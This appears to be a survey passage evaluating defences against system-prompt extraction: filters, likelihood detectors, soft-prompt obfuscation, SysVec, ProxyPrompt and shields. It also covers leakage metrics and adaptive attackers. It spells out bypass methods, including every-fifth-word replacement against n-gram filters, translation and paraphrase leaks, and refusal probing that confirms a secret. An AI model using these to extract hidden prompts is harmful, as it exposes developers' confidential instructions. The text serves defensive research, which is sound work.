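Replacing every fifth word defeats the filter on a text of any length. A text of *L* words needs *L*/5 replacements, rounded down, so the shop's forty-word prompt needs eight. Random replacement is much less effective: if each word has an independent 30% chance of changing, the probability that no five-word run survives in forty words is only about 6%. A tester who used random synonyms at that rate would therefore see the filter catch about 94% of full leaks, while an attacker who replaced only every fifth word would get past it every time.

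In the 2023 experiments, the filter reduced extraction to 0% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and one version of Vicuna, because the original attack relied on verbatim copies. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito then had models put extra symbols between the prompt's words or encrypt the prompt with a simple cipher, so that the attacker could restore it. Against the filter, this recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, the smallest of three models, and about 35% of prompts from Vicuna-33B. On Llama-2-70B, the largest, it recovered 79.8%, 69.2% and 68.0% of three sets of prompts, or about 72% on average.

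The 72% figure does not measure paraphrase, though it is often relevant to arguments about it. Most of the successes came from the extra symbols, which the attacker removed to recover the original wording. An attack counted as a success only if at least 90% of the prompt's words came back in order, so a good paraphrase would have counted as a failure.

Jawad and Brunel tested the same kind of filter on newer models in 2025. They used the Raccoon requests twice, once as they were and once with an added demand for the answer in another language. These are the percentages of attempts that their judge counted as leaks:

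| Model | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, filter | Other language, no defence | Other language, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42 | 18 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59 | 3 | 59 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 5 | 17 | 11 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter stopped 95% of the leaks from ordinary requests but only 19% of those in other languages. An English phrase list has little to match in a Portuguese answer. Surprisingly, the filter still caught some of these leaks, possibly because some answers also included the English text.

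The second set mainly tests translation, although Jawad and Brunel describe it as a test of both paraphrase and translation. The 18% for GPT-5-mini with ordinary requests is better evidence on paraphrase. Those answers all preserved the prompt's meaning, according to the judge, without repeating any five words in a row. GPT-5-mini seems to reword its prompt often without being asked to, which would also explain why so few of its leaks are near-verbatim. If the judge is right, a shop using this model could have a serious leak without a sophisticated attacker.

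### Leaks reworded on request

Wang and colleagues tested paraphrase by asking agents to restate all of a hidden skill file in other words. In eleven of the twelve combinations of scenario and request structure they tried, no output contained the full original text. The judge still estimated that the outputs disclosed between 85% and 95% of the file's content. For translation into Chinese, the estimate was 91% to 96%.

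A defensive instruction can make a model more likely to paraphrase what it leaks. With plain requests and no defence, the share of verbatim leaks in these experiments was 48%, and the judge put average disclosure at 91% of the content. An instruction not to disclose the file reduced verbatim leaks to 18%, but average disclosure fell only to 76%. A tester who counted only exact copies would wrongly conclude that the instruction had prevented more than half of the leakage.

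Wang and colleagues propose an output filter called LAN, which blocks an answer if a judge model estimates that it discloses at least 60% of the file, or if its word overlap is too high. This should catch paraphrases, and in the main test it reduced average disclosure for plain requests from 91% to 5%. But the researchers used the same judge's score to filter answers and to measure the remaining disclosure. If the judge underestimates a leak, the answer can pass the filter and look harmless in the results. A separate judge, or people, should do the final scoring.

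The paper's results for LAN on paraphrased and translated leaks are probably mislabelled. The table shows LAN letting through answers that the judge rated far above LAN's 60% limit. It also shows a filter for exact copies blocking nearly all of these answers, although they contain no exact copies. Both results contradict the filters' rules. Swapping the two labels would remove most of the contradiction, but it would reverse the paper's conclusion that LAN is too permissive with heavily altered leaks.

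### PromptKeeper's test of likelihood

PromptKeeper, which Yang and colleagues chose as the representative output detector for their own tests, looks at probabilities instead of wording. When a model copies its prompt, each next token is easy to predict. In an ordinary answer, several continuations are usually plausible, so the chosen tokens tend to have lower probabilities. PromptKeeper uses this difference as follows:

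1. Before deployment, the developer collects answers that the model wrote without the hidden prompt, and answers that leak the prompt in various languages.
2. For each answer *r* of *n* tokens, the developer computes the average log-probability *M* of its tokens, given the hidden prompt *p* and the query *q*.
3. The developer fits one normal distribution to the values of *M* for the clean answers and another to those for the leaks.
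4. When the deployed model writes an answer, PromptKeeper computes *M* and compares how well it fits the two distributions.
5. If the answer looks too much like a leak, the model writes a new one using a harmless dummy prompt.

In symbols, steps 2 and 4 use

*M* = (1/*n*) Σₜ log *P*(*r*ₜ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

Λ = *g*_leak(*M*) / *g*_clean(*M*)

where *g*_leak and *g*_clean are the heights of the two fitted curves at *M*. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the answer leaks. PromptKeeper drops this assumption and releases the answer only if Λ is below a cutoff *c*. Jiang and colleagues set *c* so that 5% of leaks would pass by mistake.

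The new answer in step 5 avoids a weakness of refusals, which can themselves reveal the secret. If the garden shop's filter blocked every answer that revealed the discount rule, an attacker could ask the assistant to repeat "the discount is five percent", then try ten and fifteen. A refusal only at ten would confirm the secret. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with a hidden word limit of 100. They tested a version of PromptKeeper that blocked answers by returning nothing, and it did so only for guesses near the true value.

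In an invented example, *M* averages −0.2 for leaks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −1.0 for clean answers, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cutoff for Λ at a 5% miss rate is then about 7. A near-verbatim leak with *M* = −0.3 has a Λ of about 28, so PromptKeeper replaces it. A paraphrased leak might have an *M* of only −0.6, because the model has several good choices for most words. Its Λ is then about 0.002, so it goes through.

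How far *M* falls depends on the model and on the paraphrase. Translation also leaves a choice of words, so including leaks in other languages should widen the distribution for leaks and make the test more sensitive to paraphrase. It should also make PromptKeeper replace more of the answers given to ordinary users. But the 5% miss rate applies only to leaks like those in the developer's collection. If paraphrases have lower values of *M* than those leaks, more than 5% of them will pass undetected.

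Short leaks are also hard to detect with *M*, because it is an average over the whole answer. Suppose a 200-token answer averages −1.0, and a verbatim copy of the discount rule replaces eleven of its tokens, at −0.05 each. The average rises only to −0.95, which still looks like a clean answer. The five-word filter would catch this leak.

In published tests on Llama-3.1, PromptKeeper lowered the similarity of the attacker's text from 91.0 to 73.1, almost the same as the 73.2 measured with no hidden prompt. A filter based on cosine similarity lowered it only to 78.7, partly because its embedding model was trained mainly on English text and missed leaks in other languages.

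These are averages over sixteen requests. Six asked for translations, like the leaks used to set up the test, one asked for a summary, and none asked for a full paraphrase. Even if the summary request had succeeded every time, the average would have changed little. The results do suggest that some of the prompt leaked. Average BLEU was only slightly higher with PromptKeeper than with no prompt (1.2 compared with 0.3, out of 100), but the reported spread was much larger (4.9 compared with 0.5), as it would be if a few answers leaked a lot.

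### A small test grid

To test the two kinds of rewording separately, a tester can write each request in its original form and in several paraphrases, then add to every version a demand for either the exact text or a restatement. Jawad and Brunel's language test similarly adds a demand to otherwise unchanged requests. *The Model's Tell* also treats verbatim and paraphrased leakage as separate settings.

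The table shows what each combination tests. The last column has invented results for a garden assistant with a defensive instruction and a five-word filter.

| Request | Leaked text | Defence that the cell probes | Leaks in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Verbatim | Every defence, in the easiest case | 0 |
| Reworded | Verbatim | Instruction or request detector, with the filter as a backup | 0 |
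| Original | Reworded | Output filter, judge or PromptKeeper, if the request gets through | 4 |
| Reworded | Reworded | All the defences together | 55 |

A tester who changed only one thing at a time would stop after the third row and report a leak rate of at most 4%. But in the second row, the instruction may have failed for most of the reworded requests while the filter caught the verbatim copies. In the third row, the filter may have been useless, and the instruction may have prevented nearly all the leaks because the requests were familiar. The fourth row exposes both weaknesses because both the request and the leaked text are reworded. For every attempt, the tester should therefore record whether the detector blocked the request, the model refused, or the filter stopped the answer.

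The filter also needs a separate test on prepared leaks, so that the result does not depend on whether the model refuses. For the five-word filter, the text of each leak is enough. For PromptKeeper, the tester also has to run each leak through the model, with the hidden prompt and a query, to get the token probabilities. The leaks should include both single rules inside long answers and paraphrases of the full prompt, because PromptKeeper may miss a verbatim rule that the five-word filter will catch, but has at least a chance of catching a full paraphrase.

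## Changing the hidden prompt itself

Filters and detectors leave the hidden prompt unchanged, so any request that gets past them can expose the developer's exact words. Other defences change what the model receives, either by surrounding the prompt with extra text or by replacing it with vectors that have no readable form. These defences are harder to test because leakage metrics compare the text an attacker extracts with the original prompt, which the model may never have received.

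### Inserted words and fake prompts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, studied how Llama-2 copies its prompt. Prompts with low perplexity, meaning text familiar to the model, leaked most often. In successful extractions, a few attention heads (parts of the model that determine which earlier words it uses) connected each word of the prompt directly to its copy in the answer. The defences they derived from these findings include random insertion, which scatters unfamiliar tokens through the prompt to raise its perplexity, and a fake prompt placed before the real one, which gives the model something else to copy. Neither defence involves optimisation.

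The table shows the percentage of prompts that leaked, counting short runs of tokens, longer runs and complete copies:

| Version of the prompt | Three-token run | Twelve-token run | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 48 | 37 |
| Random insertion | 85 | 40 | 14 |
| Fake prompt in front | 33 | 9 | 9 |
| Reworded to be less familiar | 87 | 54 | 59 |
| Reworded to be more familiar | 86 | 68 | 67 |

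Random insertion prevented more than half of the complete copies, but short fragments leaked slightly more often than before. An attacker who receives the garden shop's prompt with stray words in it can delete them.

Both kinds of rewording seemed to increase leakage, though results varied widely between attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because model-written text is familiar to a model. That explanation does not fit the less familiar version very well, since its average perplexity was 52, compared with 38 for the originals. They also describe the figures as rates for the original prompts, but a model that received only the reworded text could hardly have produced an exact copy of the original 59% of the time. The scores probably compare the output with the reworded prompt. Comparing the same outputs with the original might have made rewording look like an excellent defence.

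The fake prompt did best in 2024 but did poorly in a later test. Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, tested one against 193 extraction requests. Going by the rates they give for each task, it protected only 16 of 264 combinations of model and prompt. They kept the most promising of the 193 replies, so a fake prompt that worked against 192 requests could still fail.

### Prompt obfuscation

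Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, look for a replacement prompt *s*′ that makes the model *M* answer as it would with the original prompt *s*. For a set of user messages *u*, they minimise

Σᵤ [ CE(*M*(*s*, *u*), *M*(*s*′, *u*)) + KL(*M*(*s*, *u*), *M*(*s*′, *u*)) ]

The cross-entropy, CE, is high when the replacement makes the original answer's tokens unlikely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. Nothing in the formula rewards secrecy. The researchers rely on starting from random tokens, in the hope that the search will end far from the original wording. It works as follows:

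1. The developer collects the model's answers to 640 questions or texts, using the original prompt.
2. The search starts from ten random tokens.
3. It compares the answers five tokens at a time and adjusts the replacement to reduce the difference.
4. The developer checks the result on 160 further examples.

The first version used readable tokens and kept too much of the hidden prompt's meaning. For example, "Reply with a pirate accent" became a string of fragments that included "Speak pirate tone". Pushing the search towards less readable text made the answers less like those from the original prompt. The second version therefore adjusts a soft prompt, whose vectors need not correspond to any tokens.

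The test of soft prompts used 105 extraction requests in each of 28 conditions, covering seven styles of answer on four datasets. With ordinary prompts, an average of between 11.5 and 27.25 of the 105 requests recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens, depending on the style. With soft prompts, none of the 2,940 requests recovered that much, and one recovered at least 50%.

The match came from a condition where the hidden prompt set the style to a poem and the output contained the word "poetic". The researchers judged that the output did not refer to the hidden instructions. That may be right, but these prompts were only about ten tokens long, and anyone who sees an answer in verse already knows most of what such a prompt contains. The test shows that the attacks could not recover the wording. It is weaker evidence that obfuscation can protect secret information, because most of these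 prompts contained nothing secret.

### System vectors

*You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SysVec, which moves the instructions out of the model's input. SysVec instead adds a learned vector *v* to the hidden state *h* of one layer, so later layers receive *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the vector's strength.

To find *v*, the developer collects two answers to each question *x*. The preferred answer *y*⁺ comes from the model with the original prompt, and the rejected answer *y*⁻ comes from the model without any prompt. The method is based on direct preference optimisation, a way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. In its standard form, the loss is

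−log σ( *b* × [ log(*P*ᵥ(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(*P*ᵥ(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *P*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] )

Here *P*ᵥ and *P*₀ are the model's probabilities with and without the vector, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the vector makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Cao and colleagues tested SysVec on five applications, using system prompts that had leaked from OpenAI's GPT Store. For each application, GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions, 800 for fitting the vector and 200 for testing. They ran ten kinds of attack on three models, and GPT-4o rated how similar each extracted text was to the true prompt on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 3.57 to 8.43 without a defence and from 1.20 to 3.73 with SysVec.

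The applications kept most of their usefulness. On Llama-3, answers scored 7.32 out of 10 with the vector, 7.35 with the original prompt and 3.49 with no prompt. When a different model wrote the test questions, the vector's scores fell slightly further behind the original prompt's, by 0.08 to 0.37 points.

### ProxyPrompt

ProxyPrompt also uses a soft prompt, but its objective includes secrecy. Zhuang and colleagues minimise

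average over *q* of CE(*M*(*s*, *q*), *M*(*s*′, *q*)) + CE(*M*(*s*′ + *e*, *a*), *d*)

The first term keeps answers to normal questions *q* unchanged. In the second, *a* is a simple request for the hidden prompt, *e* is a temporary instruction to grant such requests, and *d* is a harmless text for the model to return, "Stop stealing the prompts!". The steps are:

1. Collect 100 typical questions, set aside 20 for checking, and record the model's answers with the original prompt.
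2. Start with random vectors.
3. Adjust the vectors for up to 50 passes through the questions, adding *e* only while optimising.
4. Keep the version that does best on the 20 questions set aside.

With 25 questions instead of 100, this took 5 to 8 minutes for a 3.8-billion-parameter model and 48 to 67 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The main test tried 88 system prompts on each of three models, for a total of 264 pairs. Eight prompts set mathematics problems, twenty described roles to play, and sixty gave instructions for three classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each pair, the researchers sent the 193 requests and used a trained model to choose the reply that seemed to contain most of the prompt. They counted a leak if any sentence of the original prompt had an equivalent in that reply. Two sentences were equivalent if each implied the other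 and their cosine similarity was at least 0.4.

By this measure, ProxyPrompt protected 250 of the 264 pairs, or 94.70%. The best existing defence, the five-word filter, protected 113, or 42.80%. The filter protected 64 of 88 prompts on the smallest model but only 13 on the largest. It also blocked many normal answers to the mathematics problems, probably because the answers shared phrases with the worked examples in the prompt.

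Without the second term, ProxyPrompt protected 214 pairs, or 81.06%. Most of its advantage over the filter therefore came from replacing the text with vectors. The second term, which teaches the model what to return, added about 14 percentage points. All 14 leaks from the full version were in the classification tasks, and they revealed the prompt's general purpose but no detailed instructions.

### PSM

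Developers who reach a model only through a company's web service cannot give it vectors. PSM is for them. It leaves the original prompt *P* in place and adds a protective passage *S*, called a shield, that a language model writes and improves by trial and error. Jawad and Brunel want to minimise leakage while keeping utility *U* at or above 0.9, so they give each shield a penalty score:

*L* + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − *U*)

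*L* = (1/10) × log Σₐ e^(10 × *R*ₐ)

*R*ₐ is the ROUGE-L recall of the original prompt after attack *a*. The formula for *L* gives most weight to the attacks that recover the most, so a shield can't do well by stopping only the weak ones. The search has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes five different shields.
2. The developer tests each against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions.
3. GPT-4o-mini sees up to ten of the best shields so far, with their scores, and writes five new ones.
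4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to ten rounds, or until *U* is at least 0.9 and *L* is below 0.65.

With 50 attacks, *L* is 0.39 even if every recall is zero. If all the attacks recovered the same share of the prompt, an *L* of 0.65 would mean a recall of about 0.26.

None of the requests in the final test had played a part in the optimisation. The table gives the percentage of attempts that leaked according to the judge, before and after adding the shield, on 30 application-style prompts:

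| Model | Polite requests | Override commands | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 → 13 | 42 → 8 | 42 → 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78 → 4 | 34 → 2 | 59 → 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 → 6 | 27 → 6 | 27 → 4 |

With the shield, no leak rate exceeded 5% on 30 shorter task prompts. The overlap test found leaks in at most 7% of attempts in either set. The highest rate the judge found was 13%, on GPT-5-mini, which tends to reword its prompt when it leaks. The optimiser measures leakage by shared words, so it may get little guidance on a model like this.

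Reported utility ranged from 99.73% to 114.76%. For each question, Jawad and Brunel compare the answer with a reference answer by GPT-4o, then divide the similarity with the shield by the similarity without it. Averaging these ratios can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose two answers have similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 without the shield, and both have 0.5 with it. The average similarity is 0.5 either way, but the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, which average 156%. The figures suggest that the shield caused no large general loss, but 114.76% doesn't mean it improved the answers by 15%.

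### Low similarity by construction

Suppose the garden shop replaces its discount rule with the reworded version, "Only customers who ask two times get a tenth off", and an attacker extracts this sentence word for word. Its ROUGE-L recall against the original rule is 0.09, so anyone measuring leakage by words shared with the original would conclude that the prompt was very well protected, even though the attacker has learned the discount rule.

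The problem follows from four premises:

1. The leakage metric compares the attacker's text with the wording of the original prompt.
2. The model has received a replacement and not the original.
3. An extraction can copy only wording that the model has received.
4. The replacement has different wording but makes the application behave in the same way.

If all four hold, the score will be low whether the attack succeeds or fails, so it cannot be evidence of protection.

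The fourth premise is the purpose of these defences, but the others need more care. Judges and sentence-equivalence tests partly avoid the first premise because they can detect rewording. The second is true of obfuscation, SysVec and ProxyPrompt, but not of PSM and fake prompts, which leave the original text in the input. For those two, a low overlap score at least shows that the attacker failed to copy the text.

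The third premise is true of the prompt's wording, but models can also describe what they have learned to do. The vectors of a soft prompt contain no sentence to copy. In ProxyPrompt, their cosine similarity to the nearest real tokens was only 0.11 or 0.12, so even someone who had the vectors could not recover the words by looking up the nearest tokens. But a model that follows the discount rule might explain it when asked. That explanation would share few words with the original and be just as unwelcome to the shop.

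Zhuang and colleagues show that a score based on matching text can be misleading. They had a language model restate all 88 system prompts in unusual wording, used the results as the hidden prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, and attacked them as before. Their sentence-equivalence test found leaks from 80 of the 88 prompts, even though no attack recovered 90% of an original prompt's words in order. The application kept between 92% and 101% of its original performance, depending on the task.

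Cao and colleagues avoid character-level similarity because it would favour SysVec, but one of their attacks, PLeak, has the same bias. It sends several requests and keeps the longest string the replies share. On Mistral, this raised the judge's rating from 5.02 to 7.19 without a defence, but lowered it from 1.84 to 1.40 with SysVec. The researchers explain that the replies under SysVec had similar meanings but different wording. An attacker could instead have looked for the meaning the replies shared, so the low rating may partly reflect PLeak's reliance on matching wording.

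Low similarity to the original prompt is a success if the wording itself needs protecting, for example because customers pay for it. But a competitor who wants to copy the garden assistant needs only its behaviour, and a customer who wants a discount needs only one rule, so a leak can help either of them without reproducing the original wording.

### Running the extracted prompt

A tester can check behaviour by running the extracted text as the prompt. Liang and colleagues count such an extraction as successful if the average task score with the extracted prompt is within a chosen margin *δ* of the score with the original:

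|*U*(original) − *U*(extracted)| ≤ *δ*

Like a text score, this needs a baseline, here the score with no prompt at all:

Recovered share = (*U*(extracted) − *U*(empty)) / (*U*(original) − *U*(empty))

On Llama-3, Cao and colleagues' applications scored 7.35 with the original prompt and 3.49 without one. If an extracted prompt scored 6.4, it would have recovered about 75% of the difference. A prompt guessed without any leak might also recover part of the difference, so its score is a useful second baseline.

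A low behaviour score could still hide the loss of the discount rule, so the tester also has to score each protected rule separately.

The papers differ a good deal in how far they go:

| Defence | What the model receives | How the paper scores leaks | Runs the extracted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion, fake prompt | Original plus added text | Shared tokens | Defines such a test, but the main defence results count shared tokens |
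| Obfuscation | Soft prompt | Shared words, with manual review | No |
| SysVec | Vector inside the model | Judge and embedding similarity | No |
| ProxyPrompt | Soft prompt | Shared words and equivalent sentences | Yes |
| PSM | Original plus a shield | Shared words and a judge | No |

ProxyPrompt has the best evidence. The researchers ran the extracted texts as prompts, and these did notably worse than the originals on classification tasks, where the questions don't explain what to do. They also did worse on mathematics and role-play tasks, where the questions contain their own instructions. The extracted prompts became even less useful when the researchers changed the decoy text to an instruction to refuse every question.

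Another test added a secret, a commercial strategy involving a fictitious phone brand, to the prompt of a popular image-generating assistant. The attack recovered no equivalent of any sentence in the prompt, and the assistant's measured performance did not drop.

Their behaviour test may still miss the replies most useful to an attacker. The researchers built each extracted prompt from the sentences in a single reply that were most similar to the original prompt. They conclude that this gives an advantage over real attackers, who would not have the original to compare with. But the model that chose the reply had learned to estimate how many of the original prompt's tokens a reply contained. With ProxyPrompt, the most useful reply could be one that explains the task in completely different words, and the model might discard it.

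The most revealing test in the obfuscation paper gives the attacker both the model's weights and the soft prompt. Pape and colleagues searched for readable text that would have the same effect as the soft prompt, and recovered phrases such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent". They stress that the recovered text as a whole made no sense and that few attackers would have such access. Both points are fair, but the phrase "pirate accent" reveals nearly all of a hidden instruction to reply with a pirate accent.

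### Rewriting the hidden prompt to test the defence

A defence that protects one prompt may fail on the next, so the tester should change the hidden prompt and measure again. Three changes are especially useful:

- Paraphrase it, to see whether protection depends on particular words.
- Lengthen it with realistic instructions, to see whether the defence can handle more content.
- Restructure it, for example by turning paragraphs into labelled fields, to see whether protection depends on the form.

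Each new version of the prompt should produce the same behaviour as the original, apart from any instructions added on purpose. The tester also has to attack each version without a defence, because the change alone can affect leakage. In Liang and colleagues' tests, reworded prompts appeared to leak more than the originals, and descriptions of software tools in a structured data format leaked in full more often than ordinary prose of similar length.

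After changing the hidden prompt, the tester should measure protection with the old shield and again with a shield optimised for the new prompt. If the old shield still works, the developer can edit the prompt without repeating the optimisation. If only the new shield works, the method generalises to new prompts, but the developer has to repeat the optimisation after every edit because each shield is specific to its prompt.

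In the invented example below, the garden shop tests a shield that it optimised for its original prompt. Each figure is the number of leaks in 100 attempts.

| Hidden prompt | No defence | Old shield | New shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 5 | – |
| Paraphrased | 78 | 8 | 6 |
| Lengthened | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Restructured | 84 | 41 | 7 |

The old shield still works on the paraphrased prompt, but it stops only about half of the leaks from the restructured one. It also misses 15 of the 45 leaks from the longer prompt. A new search fixes both problems.

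Defences based on vectors need a slightly different test because the vectors are the prompt. If the developer edits the old text without repeating the optimisation, the application keeps following the old instructions. The developer can, however, add new text beside the vectors. Zhuang and colleagues added a harmless rule about the assistant's favourite colour to 20 role-play prompts on each of three models. The assistant followed the rule in all 60 cases, and the attacks still recovered no equivalent sentence from the protected part. The added rule remains ordinary text without this protection, so if the garden shop added next month's discount in this way, the discount could leak.

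Their main test also provides some evidence about paraphrase with repeated optimisation, since each classification task had twenty different prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model leaked 5 of the 20 prompts for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The wording or the random starting vectors may explain why only some prompts leaked. Running the optimisation several times for each prompt would help to separate the two effects.

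The other papers provide less evidence here. Pape and colleagues obfuscated one long prompt from a real application and showed that the answers stayed similar, but their extraction tests used the short style prompts. Cao and colleagues tested five applications but did not vary any application's prompt. Jawad and Brunel's results on 60 prompts show that PSM can work on many different texts, but not whether a shield still works after its prompt is edited. Yang and colleagues later re-tested several of these defences on prompts from public collections. Obfuscation and SysVec still leaked least, but they made the answers noticeably less useful.

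### Long prompts are harder to extract anyway

Lengthening a prompt can make a defence look better than it is. Li and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with simple extraction requests, using 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

| Level | Contents | Approximate tokens | Includes defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role | 100 | No |
| 2 | A role, plus an output format or tools | 250 | No |
| 3 | A role, format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 | No |
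| 4 | Level 3 plus reminders and dummy prompts | 600 | Yes |
| 5 | Real prompts from commercial services | Over 4,000 | Some may |

All five similarity measures declined gradually from level 1 to level 5. The fall at level 4 could come from the added defences, and the level 5 prompts come from a different source and may contain their own defences. Only the first three levels clearly show that extraction gets harder even when no defences are added. Length and structure increase together across those levels, so the study doesn't show which matters more. A tester could find out by reformatting one prompt without lengthening it and adding plain text to another.

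Liang and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the effect of prompt length depends on what counts as a leak. On Llama-2, longer prompts leaked in full less often, but short fragments of them leaked more often. For prompts averaging 663 tokens, the attacks recovered a run of twelve tokens nearly every time. A longer prompt gives the model more chances to make a mistake in a full copy, but it also contains more fragments that could leak.

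A metric that requires 90% of the prompt to leak will therefore tend to make a defence look better on long prompts, while one that counts any leaked sentence may make it look worse. Zhuang and colleagues found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an AI agent carries out tasks such as cooling an object in the fridge. Each prompt contained two long worked examples. With no defence, the 90% test detected no leaks in any of the three tasks, while the sentence-equivalence test detected leaks in all of them. A developer who used only the 90% test could therefore have reported that a useless defence gave perfect protection.

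ProxyPrompt reduced the sentence-equivalence leaks in ALFWorld to zero, so the length of the prompts doesn't fully explain its success. But performance on the complicated tasks was harder to preserve. The agent kept between 35% and 78% of its original performance with 100 training examples, and between 78% and 100% with 400.

Comparing two defences tested on prompts of different lengths can be misleading. Suppose one defence reduces leaks from 90% to 20% on 100-token prompts, and another reduces them from 30% to 15% on 4,000-token prompts. The second has the lower final leak rate, but it stops only half of the leaks, while the first stops more than three quarters. To compare them fairly, the tester would have to run both on the same prompts and report the leak rate without a defence at each length.

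## Random rewordings and attackers who adapt

Suppose the garden shop has a model paraphrase an extraction request in fifty ways, sends every version to its assistant, and finds no leak. The shop might reason as follows:

1. Random paraphrases of a known request did not extract the hidden prompt.
2. Attackers will send requests much like those paraphrases.
3. If single requests rarely succeed, attackers will rarely succeed.
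4. The defence is therefore robust.

The first step is only as reliable as the leakage metric and the paraphrases. A defence with a small leak rate could also produce fifty clean results, though a confidence bound can put an upper limit on that rate. Even if the measurement is sound, the argument fails at the second and third steps.

A paraphrasing model keeps the meaning of the request and usually its strategy, whereas an attacker can change both. Random sampling is also bad at finding rare failures. If one in a thousand possible rewordings gets past the defence, a random sample of fifty will include none of the successful ones 95% of the time. An attacker needs to find only one, and can then reuse or publish it.

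Ready-made attack collections have a similar weakness, because their writers did not have the tested defence in mind. When Li and colleagues added a plain instruction against disclosure, all the extraction attacks they tried, including their own, became much less effective. They had expected this, since nobody had designed those attacks to get past a defence. The instruction may have been strong, but it seems more likely that it was weak and untested, because many of the leaking applications in the 1,200-application study already had such an instruction.

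### Average and worst-case leakage

The third step treats an average as if it were a limit. Let *q*₁, *q*₂ … *q*ₙ be the probabilities that each of *n* rewordings extracts the hidden prompt in one attempt. Then

Average leakage = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*

Worst-case leakage = the largest of *q*₁, *q*₂ … *q*ₙ

An attacker who picks one rewording at random and tries it once can expect the average leakage, while an attacker who already knows the best rewording gets the worst-case leakage. The largest leakage measured in a test is only a lower limit on the true worst case, because attackers can use rewordings that the tester never tried.

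Most attackers fall somewhere in between, with no special knowledge but plenty of attempts. If each rewording leaks 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of fifty leaks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So a defence that stops 98% of requests loses the prompt to about 64% of attackers who send fifty.

This figure depends on how the leaks are distributed across the rewordings. For a single application, attempts in separate conversations are roughly independent, but some rewordings may work better than others. If their leak rates are *q*₁ to *q*₅₀, the chance that all fifty fail is (1 − *q*₁) × … × (1 − *q*₅₀). For an average rate of 2%, this product is highest when all the rates are equal, so 64% is the lowest possible chance of a leak. The average is also 2% if one rewording leaks every time and the other 49 never do, but then an attacker who tries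 all fifty is certain to succeed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same request, a 2% leak rate over fifty rewordings means that exactly one of them always leaks.

The chance can be lower than 64% when the 2% is an average over many hidden prompts. Rewordings sent to the same application share its prompt, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The table shows some possibilities, all with an average leakage of 2%:

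| How the leaks are distributed | Chance that at least one of fifty rewordings leaks |
|---|---|
| 2% of prompts leak to every rewording, the rest to none | 2% |
| 10% of prompts leak to each rewording 20% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| Rewordings form ten independent groups of five, and each group leaks together | 18% |
| Every rewording leaks independently | 64% |
| One rewording always leaks, the rest never | 100% |

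There is some evidence that real leaks cluster by prompt. For example, the fourteen prompts that leaked despite ProxyPrompt all belonged to classification tasks. A low overall leak rate does little to help a developer whose prompt is vulnerable. In the second row, an attacker with fifty rewordings is almost certain to extract such a prompt. A tester should therefore record how many rewordings extracted each prompt, as well as the average over all prompts.

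### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers often respond to this problem by testing an adaptive attack, but they use the word for at least three different things:

- A response-adaptive attack changes its next request according to the last answer. The attacker may not know that a defence exists.
- A defence-aware attack uses knowledge of the defence. Someone who knows about the garden shop's five-word filter can ask for a copy with every fifth word replaced, and may need only one request.
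- A defence-optimised attack comes from a search that scores candidates by how well they get past that particular defence. The attacker might run a copy of the shop's model and filter at home and try thousands of requests.

Papers on related attacks use "adaptive" in different ways. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which covers prompt injection in groups of medical AI agents, separates the first two meanings. Its "adaptive" attacker can rewrite an attack up to five times after seeing the system's final answers, but is not told about the defence. This attacker succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. A separate set of "defence-aware" attacks targets each step of the defence. The adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) both knows how the defence works and gets up to ten rounds of feedback.

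*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to produce forbidden content. It uses "adaptive" only for an attacker who knows the exact defensive rule and can optimise against it. The paper tests the defence only against attackers who know nothing about it, and does not claim robustness to adaptive attackers.

The following tests of leakage defences also differ in what they give the attacker:

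| Test | Reacts to responses? | Knows the defence? | Optimised against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard, by Nayan and colleagues | Yes | No | Not deliberately |
| AREA with targeted requests, by Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| LeakGauge, detector-unaware, in *The Model's Tell* | No | No | No |
| LeakGauge, detector-aware, in *The Model's Tell* | No | Yes | Yes |

### AdvGuard against attacks that react

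In their October 2026 paper, Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between four models and the automated attacks PLeak and LeakAgent. When AdvGuard blocked a request, the attack received a standard denial that it could take into account. AdvGuard reduced exact-match leaks from 73–95% of prompts without a defence to 0–1%.

Substring matches fell from 74–98% to 1–9%. The 9% came from LeakAgent on the model Qwen2.5, where the exact-match rate was only 1%. Since a substring match requires the entire prompt, LeakAgent still extracted about one in eleven prompts in full. The average ROUGE-L score for this combination was 0.52, compared with 0.12–0.30 for the other seven.

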